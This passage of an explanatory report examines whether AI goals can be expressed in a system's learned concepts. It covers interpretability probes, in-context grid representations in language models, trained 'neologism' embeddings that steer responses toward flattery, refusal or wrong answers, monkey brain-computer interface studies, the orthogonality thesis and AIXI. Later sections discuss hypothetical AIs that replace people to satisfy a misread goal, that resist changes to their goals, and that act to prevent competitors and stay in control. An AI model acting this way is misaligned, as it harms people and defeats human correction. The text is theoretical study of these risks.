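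*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Understandable neurons would make it easier to list a network's features, but some goals could still be hard to express because a goal may depend on a combination of thousands of neurons.

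Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches. Someone who searched only for a "harmful text" neuron would underestimate what the model's activations contain. So even if no single neuron tracks a goal's referent, one still has to try combinations of neurons before concluding that the referent is absent.

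### Deciding for a particular goal

These results suggest the following order of tests for a given goal and network:

1. State the goal, the situations it covers and the read-outs that the system could realistically use.
2. Train the best available predictor of the right action on the network's full input, including earlier inputs, and test it on new cases. If it does no better than a fixed guess, the likely diagnosis is an absent referent. A better predictor might still find something, unless there is an independent reason to think the input carries no information.
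3. Train an equally powerful predictor on the activations. If it does much worse, the network has probably discarded information, and retraining may recover it. If it beats guessing but levels off below the result from the full input, the categories are probably too coarse or cut across the goal's.
4. Start with a linear read-out and increase its complexity, recording the accuracy on new data and on an untrained copy of the network. If a simple read-out fails and a more complex one succeeds, the goal is a composition, and the complexity indicates its cost.
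5. Change the relevant activations and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

Suppose someone wants to adapt the Othello network to finish games with as many white discs as possible. Knowing which discs are white at every stage would help it do this. The input contains this information, because the moves so far determine the board completely. The two-layer probes recovered the colours with error rates as low as 1.7%, so the activations retain nearly all of it. This rules out an absent referent and makes wrong grain unlikely.

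Under a linear bound, colour is nevertheless outside the network's ontology, because the linear probes for black and white did badly. The later probes show why. A disc is white if either it belongs to the player about to move or Black is about to move, but not both. This has the same structure as Goal C, with ownership and turn in place of colour and strap. Colour is therefore a very short composition, so a read-out with one extra layer should be enough.

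The last step is to change the network's record of who owns a particular disc and see whether its next move fits the altered board. If it does, the network uses that record to choose moves, and an engineer can build on it. If it doesn't, a new read-out can still use the recorded colours, but the network currently chooses moves using something else.

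## What have experiments with unfamiliar concepts found?

Researchers examined the Othello network for features it might already have. Researchers can also give a trained system a task that needs something outside its existing features and see how well it performs. They have come close to this by giving familiar words new roles within a text, by adding single words to a language model's vocabulary, and by changing how a monkey's brain activity moves a cursor.

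### Familiar words in new places

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They produced a long list of words by moving randomly between neighbouring cells, and gave it to the language model Llama-3.1-8B without explanation. If "apple" and "sand" are neighbours on the grid, they often follow each other in the list, although their usual meanings are unrelated.

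As the list grew, the model's activations for the 16 words came to form a grid. Park and colleagues averaged each word's recent activations and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough text, the words appeared in roughly their places on the hidden grid. To measure the match, they used this sum over all pairs of words:

E = Σ A_ij × ‖h_i − h_j‖²

h_i is the average activation for word *i*, and A_ij is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E falls as neighbours move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word predictions began to improve quickly.

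A model could also predict the next word by remembering which words had followed the current one. After 50 words on a 25-word grid, there is about an 87% chance that the current word has appeared before, so a model that needed only one earlier sighting would soon do well. Llama improved slowly at first and then much faster, which didn't fit a rule based on one or two sightings. The faster phase began later on larger grids.

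In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four other open-weight models. On grids of 16 or 25 words, the activations matched the layout best after 100 to 1,550 words of text. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, needed 350 words for the 16-word grid. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 links between neighbours, so a 350-word walk crosses each link about 15 times on average. The layout contains only about 41 bits of information, because there are 16!/8 ways to arrange the words if we ignore rotations and reflections.

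In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Gemma 2 27B, on a grid of 36 words. The model scored valid and invalid next words about the same within the first 64 words, but the gap widened as the text grew to 1,024 words. The test walks through the grid were new to the model, and including the same walk once near the start of the text barely changed the scores, so the model wasn't relying only on copying.

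Park and colleagues tested whether the grid affected predictions by shifting one word's activations along the two main directions to match another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the second word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. Matching a third direction raised this to 68%. Position on the grid therefore counts as a feature in the causal sense used here, although these directions don't fully explain the predictions.

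A model can form new features without replacing old ones. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the ordinary weekly circle remained in the two main directions of the model's representations, and the new ring appeared in the next two. The model's predictions followed the real order of the days at first and the shuffled order later.

A language model's ontology therefore depends partly on the text it is reading. Before the walk begins, a word's position on the grid is an absent referent because the model has no information about it. The text then supplies that information, as a new sensor would, and the model builds a feature for the position without any change to its weights.

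### Features that a model builds but doesn't use

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use such a feature for anything other than continuing the list. They call a representation *inert* for a task if the model has it but it does not causally affect the model's response.

The first experiment made a small change to the original task. In one version, the walk began the model's own response, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was part of the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word. The open models reliably chose a valid word in the first version but often failed in the second, and longer walks did not help. The models' activations matched the grid about equally well in both versions.

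They then designed a task called *adaptive world modeling*. The model reads a walk and then a few pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "go two cells down". If "wing" is two cells below "city", one pair might be "city" and "wing". The model then has to apply the same rule to a new word. The words' usual meanings don't help, so the model has to work out the layout from the walk and the rule from the pairs.

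On the 4 × 4 grid, the open models got about 40% right, whether the rule was to go one cell down or two. Guessing can do nearly as well. For the one-step rule, picking any word that had appeared next to the given word in the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, only eight pairs of words fit, and the examples use six of them. That leaves three words that appear in neither the examples nor the question. The answer is one of those three, so guessing among them would also be right a third of the time.

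When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some open models scored above 75% on the same grid, so the models' difficulty was mostly not with the rule. The activations matched the layout less well when the words appeared in the example pairs than in the walk. Showing the models several solved versions of the task first didn't help much.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before they answer. With walks of 1,500 steps, these models did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt stated the layout. They could often tell that a walk came from a grid of a certain size, which is easier than placing every word on it. The models scored higher when told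 the size of the grid, but they still made errors.

Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning lowered its scores, but turning reasoning off sometimes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores. All four models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

The difficulty with grids is in computing the answer, since the prompt contains everything needed for a perfect score. A short program could list each word's neighbours, put the four words with only two neighbours in the corners, and fill in the rest. It could then use the example pairs to work out which direction counts as down. In this report's terms, the goal is a composition of features that the model has or could compute, but the model fails to compose them.

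### Training a single new word

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before processing it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding.

Each new word got its meaning from examples. For a word meaning flattery, each example contained a question, such as "How do I get promoted?", followed by a request for an answer of the new kind. The example also included a flattering response from a stronger model and an ordinary response. Training adjusted the word's embedding to make the flattering response more likely. Each word had 2,100 examples, based on 700 questions.

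Hewitt and colleagues measured how far the new word moved the model's responses toward the examples, as a percentage of the gap between the model's usual responses and the examples. For "single sentence", the usual responses averaged 42.9 sentences and the examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, which brought the average response down to about two sentences. A score above 100% means that the model went further than the examples.

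Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma a series of questions about what each new word meant. A second model condensed the answers into one instruction, and they tested whether Gemma behaved the same way when this instruction replaced the word. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

| Quality of the responses | New word | Description based on the model's answers | Model's first synonym |
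|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, but they did much worse for frequent use of "like". Even that lower score may be too high, because the second model may have been influenced by the unusually frequent use of "like" in Gemma's answers themselves.

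A description of a concept can steer a model without helping a person understand the concept. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its "single sentence" word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

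In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) tried the method on another model, Mistral 7B, where an embedding has 4,096 numbers. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young children, and compared them with plain instructions. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the figures were 69.2% for the word and 85.7% for the instruction. When a prompt used both words, the scores fell to 84.5% for shortness and 23.4% for suitability for children.

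Both words also did better than adjusting 3.4 million of the model's parameters on the same examples, but this comparison is weak because the researchers did not look for the best settings for that method, and the adjusted model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit.

Mistral gave sensible synonyms for the children's word, including "childlike" and "simple". Its answers became more technical when it was asked for "not" the new kind of answer, and still more technical when it was asked for "anti". When asked to describe the word, it occasionally invented other words, such as "poornessily". The researchers suspect that it was trying to write the new word itself, which it had never been trained to produce.

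### A new concept or a new name?

Since the rest of the network stays the same, a new embedding can only trigger computations the network could already do. The results mostly suggest that the trained embeddings name things the model could already express. On Mistral, plain English instructions worked about as well as the new embeddings or better, and Gemma's own descriptions of its new words reproduced most of their effect.

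The best candidate for a new concept is a word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to produce responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to Gemma's usual ones. This quality has no simple description in English. The new word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model was instead given five examples in the prompt. But short responses also tend to have this quality, and a word trained at the same time to produce short responses gave more probable ones slightly more often, 72% of the time.

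Hewitt and colleagues point out that the word does more than shorten responses. When they asked for responses that were both more probable and full of numbers, only 4% of the responses were short. But only 24% were more probable, so the word was much less effective when it couldn't work by shortening responses.

A name can be useful even if the concept isn't new, because it shortens descriptions, as chunking does, and can combine with other words. Gemma did far worse when it had to learn the same qualities from ten examples in its prompt. These experiments therefore concern long composition. They show a difficulty that training can reduce, not a limit, since the model could produce nearly all of these behaviours once it had the right input.

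An embedding could also store new information. At 16 bits per number, the 4,096 numbers in a Mistral embedding take up 65,536 bits, more than ten times the 6,200 bits in the list of recalled crates. These experiments don't test whether the network could read such a list from an embedding.

Even then, a new word couldn't fix an absent referent like the one in Goal A, because its embedding is the same for every crate and so carries no information about whether a particular crate is contaminated. A new word could help with wrong grain if the network's activations contained the finer detail and the word led the network to use it. Training that changes all the weights can go further. Hewitt and colleagues cite research that found superhuman chess concepts in AlphaZero, which learned from the results of games against itself.

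### Moving a cursor with brain activity

A *brain–computer interface* converts recorded brain activity into commands for a computer. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) used one to study which patterns of activity two rhesus monkeys could learn to produce. Electrodes in the motor cortex, an area that controls movement, recorded 85 to 91 signals from nearby neurons. The monkeys used this activity to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets.

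Some neurons tend to become active together, so their signals do not vary independently. Each day, the researchers identified ten patterns that captured most of this shared variation. Combinations of these patterns form a ten-dimensional space, which Sadtler and colleagues call the *intrinsic manifold*, within the much larger space of possible activity. The interface calculated the strength of each pattern and converted the ten strengths into the cursor's speed and direction.

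Once a monkey could control the cursor well, the researchers changed the interface in one of two ways. A *within-manifold* change shuffled the ten strengths, so a pattern that had moved the cursor left might now move it up. The monkey could regain control by using its usual patterns differently. An *outside-manifold* change shuffled the signals from the neurons before the interface looked for patterns, so the monkey needed combinations of activity it did not normally produce. Sadtler, quoted by the institute NICHD, compared such changes to turning a computer mouse upside down in someone's hand.

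One monkey had 600 attempts with each new mapping and the other had 400. The monkeys generally regained good control in 42 sessions with within-manifold changes, but their performance generally stayed poor in 54 sessions with outside-manifold changes. When the researchers restored the original mapping, the monkeys briefly did worse after within-manifold sessions, which suggests that they had adapted to the new mapping. They showed no such after-effect after outside-manifold sessions.

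Sadtler and colleagues checked several other explanations. The two kinds of change initially hurt performance about equally and required similar changes in the activity of individual neurons. For one monkey, they also matched the number of possible mappings. Ten patterns can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways, far more than either monkey could have tried, but the monkeys could see how each attempt went wrong.

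*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (Feulner and Clopath, 2021) describes a later experiment in which monkeys learned outside-manifold mappings through progressive training over several days. Their failure to do so within a single session was therefore at least partly due to too little training time. It would count as a limit on what they could learn only if we treated the connections between their neurons as fixed.

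### Why new patterns take longer to learn

Feulner and Clopath simulated the task with an artificial neural network to find out why outside-manifold learning was slow. The network had to change its internal connections to compensate for each new mapping. When they gave every neuron exact feedback on how its activity should change, the network learned both kinds of mapping equally well, with similar amounts of change to its connections. An explanation based on an earlier model was that outside-manifold learning was slower because it needed larger changes.

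A real brain has to work out for itself how each neuron contributes to the cursor's errors. Feulner and Clopath had the network estimate this by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movements. For within-manifold changes, six attempts gave almost as good an estimate as 50. For outside-manifold changes, the method failed because the network's usual activity revealed too little about the effects of unusual activity. The network could learn outside-manifold changes if the researchers introduced them in stages, much as partial scores helped with the washing unit.

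If the connections can't change, however, practice may not overcome the difficulty. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated a network whose activity could not leave a fixed space of a few dimensions, and trained only the read-out. They found that performance depended on how well the read-out aligned with that space. In the extreme case, an interface that responds only to activity outside the space would produce no cursor movement, however long the network practised.

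The comparison with an AI system's ontology is loose. The monkeys could see the cursor and the target, so they didn't lack any concept that the goal required. They had trouble producing the neural activity that would achieve it. The equivalent for the crate machine would be rewiring the arm that ships and scraps crates, which would leave the machine's ability to recognise crates unchanged. A within-manifold change resembles needing a new read-out from existing features, and an outside-manifold change resembles needing new features, but the monkeys' features are patterns of output and don't describe the world.

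The manifold's boundary is also only an estimate. Sadtler and colleagues used 10 patterns every day for consistency, although the best-fitting number ranged from 4 to 16. They recorded only a small sample of the neurons in the motor cortex, and they caution that the number of patterns probably depends on what the animal is doing.

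## Can a goal be too large for a system to hold?

So far, this report has distinguished limits from shortfalls that more computation, memory, data or search would remove. But every physical system has a finite amount of each. If a goal needs more memory than a system will ever have, the shortfall may be as lasting as a limit.

Suppose the crate machine has only 4,000 bits of memory for the earlier goal of scrapping 500 recalled crates, whose serial numbers take about 6,200 bits to list. The machine could store about 300 of the numbers and miss the other 200 crates. In principle, it could instead store a looser rule that catches all 500 but also scraps about 3,700 good crates. If someone posts the list where the machine's camera can see it, the machine only has to store the goal "scrap whatever is on the list".

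Researchers have mostly discussed this problem as an objection to the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom proposed, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If some goals are too large for some agents, the thesis needs at least one exception.

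### The weak and strong forms

Arbital distinguishes two forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, meaning that an agent could feasibly work out how to achieve it, then some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, so pursuing the goal is no harder than working out which actions would achieve it.

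Suppose aliens paid you a fortune for every paperclip you made. You would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong form of the thesis, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as you would be, or as a much more intelligent version of you would be. But there are some goals that nobody could work out how to achieve for any payment. One of Arbital's examples is to make a scrambled numerical summary of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. If an agent that wanted this also failed, that wouldn't count against the thesis.

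Both forms concern which agents could exist, not which ones people will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the usual arguments establish only this kind of possibility, and calls "orthogonality" a poor name for it. In an informal online poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship, which is a much stronger claim.

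### What the worm shows

The 2026 essay that distinguished internal from revealed goals argues that the thesis is false for internal goals, because an agent can only have goals that fit the language of its world model. A worm, for example, can't want a job. According to the essay, greater intelligence doesn't remove this restriction, because an agent inside the world is always smaller than the world and has to compress it, so some concepts will be too large to fit. The essay accepts that the thesis is easier to defend for revealed goals, since an observer can describe them in a richer language than the agent's.

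The worm is a counterexample to Bostrom's version if "any level of intelligence" includes a worm's. It doesn't affect Arbital's weak form, which only requires that for each tractable goal, some agent, possibly a very intelligent one, can pursue it. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* avoids the problem by explicitly limiting the thesis to highly intelligent agents and to goals that are "of feasible complexity" and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

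A reader of the 2026 essay replied that the strong form already allows for such cases, because a concept's complexity is part of how tractable the goal is. Whether this is right depends on what counts as tractability. On Arbital, tractability covers only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve the goal. So if an agent had special trouble ensuring that it kept pursuing the goal, or designing a successor that shared it, that would count against the thesis.

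We can use the aliens to separate the two kinds of difficulty. If they offered to pay the worm for getting a job, it would still fail, because it can't work out which actions lead to a job without some model of jobs. An agent needs that model whether it wants the job for its own sake or for the payment, so the exemption does cover the complexity of the concept. It also covers the recall list, because any agent needs the 6,200 bits to scrap exactly the right crates.

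But some difficulties affect only the agent with the final goal. A paid agent that discovers new physics can learn what counts as a paperclip by seeing what the aliens pay for. Unless its goal defers to somebody else's judgement, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to carry the concept over to its new ontology by itself, and the exemption doesn't seem to cover that work.

### Agents smaller than their worlds

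An agent that is part of its environment can't store an accurate, detailed model of the whole environment, as *Embedded Agency* explains. So, by the earlier counting argument, some goals won't fit. A machine with a million bits of memory could hold fewer than one in 2⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the possible goals over 20 yes-or-no features.

But almost all of these goals are lists without any pattern, so the argument doesn't show that any goal a person could explain is too large. An agent also doesn't need a detailed model of the world to have a goal about it. For example, you can want fewer traffic accidents without knowing where every road is.

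Mathematical results on ideal agents leave this question open. Arbital describes formulas for agents that can pursue any given goal, but these agents are larger than their environments. As of early 2017, the most advanced designs, which could also reason about themselves, needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. For a size of 10, that could mean around 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to Arbital, there is no apparent reason why practical versions should be possible for some goals and not for others, but this doesn't prove that they are possible for all goals.

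Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in a comment on Arbital's article that larger goals might make agents slightly less efficient. If an agent devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage to its goal, the goal can't directly shape the smallest details of its behaviour. A larger goal takes up more storage, so it may require a little more work. An agent could store a complicated goal indirectly, as "whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even that description may be longer than the simplest possible goal. Christiano expected these losses to be "regrettable but far from catastrophic".

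### A translation that might not fit

A goal that can be stated briefly in human concepts may need an enormously long description in an AI's concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of the disagreement between the two about AI to this possibility. Wentworth expects different learners to arrive at mostly the same concepts, such as the temperature of a gas, a view called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky rejects this hypothesis and expects AIs to have concepts fundamentally unlike ours, at least where it matters.

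Wentworth first considers an extreme case in which a faithful translation of human concepts is too long to fit in the AI. The AI then can't follow instructions as people mean them, because it can't represent what the words mean, and this would remain true unless the AI were larger. If its goal is to keep humans around, it will use its own concept of "human" and may replace people with something that fits this concept but takes fewer resources.

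Wentworth calls this case oversimplified. In the milder version, the translation fits but is long, so people would need very high precision to give the AI the right goal. Suppose each part of the translation independently has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. A translation with 100 parts will be entirely right 90% of the time, but one with 10,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts. Better training could reduce the error rate, so the length makes the task harder rather than impossible. The harm from each mistake also matters, since some may make no practical difference. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts.

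Yudkowsky replied that the differences would depend on the subject. An AI's concepts for predicting the natural world might match ours fairly well, and it wouldn't be surprising if it had thoughts about electrons. Its concepts of actions and what they can achieve would match less well. He expected the largest differences in *reflective* concepts, which depend partly on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because an AI may have no notion of effort and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He considers both human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, heavily reflective.

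Another participant said that human values are reflective because, for example, people care about their own emotions and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe hardly refers to the robot.

The main objection was that one can restate a reflective concept as facts about the person who uses it. If we met intelligent aliens, we could learn to predict what they find easy to understand without finding the same things easy. An AI could similarly use a model of people to represent "easy for people to understand". The concept is then a long composition, and it is too large only if the necessary model of people is. Another commenter expected any AI that predicts people efficiently to represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals saves computation. But as we saw with deference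 to human verdicts, an AI can represent people's values without acting on them.

Yudkowsky also suspected that the length of the translation wasn't the main disagreement. Even if an AI's ontology contained a reasonably short translation of what its builders wanted, he doubted that machine learning could reliably make the AI pursue it. Wentworth answered that they probably agreed about this, and that his own hopes rested mostly on other methods.

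### Keeping information for other goals

Memory also matters if a single system has to be ready for many goals. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge distinguishes *design-time orthogonality*, where engineers can build a system for any goal, from *run-time orthogonality*, where the same system can switch between arbitrary goals while it is operating.

If a system has separate parts for modelling the world, ranking outcomes and making plans, someone can give it a new goal by replacing only the part that ranks outcomes. But planning every step takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train a network to choose actions directly. This ties the network to the reward they used in training. If they train the entire system on that reward, it may never learn anything about the world that the reward doesn't depend on.

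A machine built only for Goal C can store one bit per crate, recording whether to scrap it. A machine that must be ready for any goal about the 48 kinds of crate needs about 5.6 bits per crate. If crates had 1,000 independent yes-or-no properties, the general machine would need 1,000 bits per crate, while the specialised one might still need only one.

Engineers can save memory and computation by letting a system discard details that its current goal doesn't need. If a later goal depends on those details, the system can't fully pursue it unless retraining recovers them.

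Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about design time, and Millidge agreed to look for a better name for the run-time version. The objection seems right, because the thesis allows each goal to have its own specially built agent. Another reader suggested that large models trained on human data have a limited kind of run-time orthogonality, because they can pursue most goals a person might plausibly have. Millidge expects real systems to fall between full flexibility and full specialisation. The efficiency they lose by being flexible will affect whether people end up with a few general systems or many specialised ones.

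### Do goals survive greater intelligence?

The strong form would be harder to defend if agents struggled to keep their goals as they became more intelligent, because its exemption doesn't cover that difficulty. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) draws on Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis*. According to Taylor, an agent's values aren't neatly separate from its beliefs. Greater intelligence improves its beliefs and tends to change its values too, but it doesn't lead every agent to the same values.

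One argument against treating an agent's values as separate from its beliefs is that behaviour doesn't show where one ends and the other begins. Suppose one machine believes that 20% of crates are contaminated and treats shipping a contaminated crate as four times as bad as scrapping a clean one. Another believes that 50% are contaminated and treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If both respond to evidence in the same way, they will make the same decision about every crate. Since beliefs change as an agent learns, it may be unrealistic to expect a separate set of values that learning never changes. But the argument doesn't rule out building an agent with separate parts for beliefs and values.

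Another argument is that an agent states its goals in terms of its ontology, and becoming more intelligent often means adopting a new ontology. Paperclips may be a natural category for an agent about as intelligent as people but an awkward one for an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. De Blanc's method for translating goals into a new ontology has serious gaps, and no satisfactory general method is known. Goals that reuse an agent's existing concepts also have shorter descriptions, so some combinations of mind and goal are simpler than others.

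The evidence from humans is mixed. One commenter on the selection essay pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, even though this drastically changes their ontology. Another replied that losing or gaining a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal.

The selection essay accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but argues that such agents would tend to lose in competition. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating between its improving physics and its old concept of a paperclip, which takes computation. It also has to resist changes that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The essay predicts that competition would favour an agent that values intelligence for its own sake, because that agent has less of this work to do.

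The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser would also pursue knowledge and resources, because they help it make paperclips. The essay accepts this but argues that the goal probably would not survive long periods of reflection and competition. The objection it treats as strongest is that an agent with a simple goal might need to win only once, if it could then prevent anyone else from competing. The essay responds that staying in control would still take great intelligence, since the agent would have to repair itself, watch its successors and anticipate new threats.

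Critics replied that the strong form concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, even in a universe without competitors. It was never meant to imply that every goal is equally likely to arise through training or competition. They added that people worried about AI already think it is difficult to keep a goal stable. One commenter doubted that selection favours intelligence, given the success of ants, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the world, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

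The argument also depends on how much computation the translation takes, which the essay doesn't estimate. In his exchange on Arbital, Christiano considered two projects whose productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% disadvantage is still more productive about 48% of the time. If the projects compete over 100 independent periods and their growth multiplies from one to the next, its chance of coming out ahead falls to about 30%. A small disadvantage can therefore become decisive if the competition lasts long enough, but may matter little in a short one.

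The essay lists observations that would count against its thesis, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training goals through major changes of ontology, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that pursue intelligence.

### A bad language with unlimited computation

For prediction, an agent with unlimited computation can use any universal language to describe the world with little loss. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an ideal predictor that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. If the data follow a deterministic computable pattern, the predictor makes at most a constant multiple of as many mistakes as the length of the shortest program for that pattern. By the invariance theorem, switching to another universal language changes this length by at most a constant.

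AIXI, the theoretical agent that couldn't care about diamonds, uses the same kind of weights to choose actions. Leike and Hutter proved that it has no similar guarantee. They start with any rule for acting that a computer could follow, such as "always pull the left lever". They then define a hypothesis, ν, on which the world behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives it no reward ever again once it breaks the rule. If ξ is AIXI's original mixture of hypotheses, the new mixture is:

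ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε at 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total weight. While the agent follows the rule, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. On a scale from 0 (no reward ever) to 1 (the highest possible reward at every step), breaking the rule is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the weighted average is below 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from following the rule, it will keep pulling the left lever, even if the right lever would give it the highest reward every time.

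The new language doesn't have to make ordinary hypotheses much longer. Any program from the original language needs only about seven extra bits, because −log₂ 0.01 is 6.6, and that would hardly affect a predictor. But suppose AIXI earns a reward for every bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow the rule and do worse than random guessing. It avoids this problem if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of losing later rewards has no effect.

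Another of Leike and Hutter's languages makes AIXI indifferent between all actions for a lifetime of *m* steps. Every program in this language begins with *m* bits that determine which of the agent's actions to reverse. Averaged over all reversals, every sequence of actions leads to the same results, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. Leike and Hutter consider both languages unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A definition could require short translations to and from a reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference language.

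AIXI goes wrong because it explores too little. A predictor receives the next observation whatever it believes, so the evidence gradually corrects its bias. AIXI's observations depend on its actions, and a strong enough bias can stop it from ever taking the action that would reveal the mistake. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Thompson sampling avoids this. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. Its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation. A different rule could therefore do better than AIXI with the same information and actions, so AIXI's failure isn't a limit on agents in general. More computation wouldn't help AIXI, because it already has an unlimited amount.

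Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss a related method that must take actions even when it expects them to turn out extremely badly. An agent can also satisfy this kind of guarantee by entering a trap and then doing as well as possible inside it.

In these examples, the agent's goal is always to maximise reward, and the language affects only its beliefs about how to do so, so they don't show that a goal with a long description leads to failure. They do raise a problem for the orthogonality thesis, which assumes that agents have levels of intelligence. A well-known measure of intelligence, proposed by Legg and Hutter in 2007, averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some language gives it a score as close to the maximum as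 one likes. On this measure, an agent's level of intelligence depends on the choice of language, as does the length of its goal's description.
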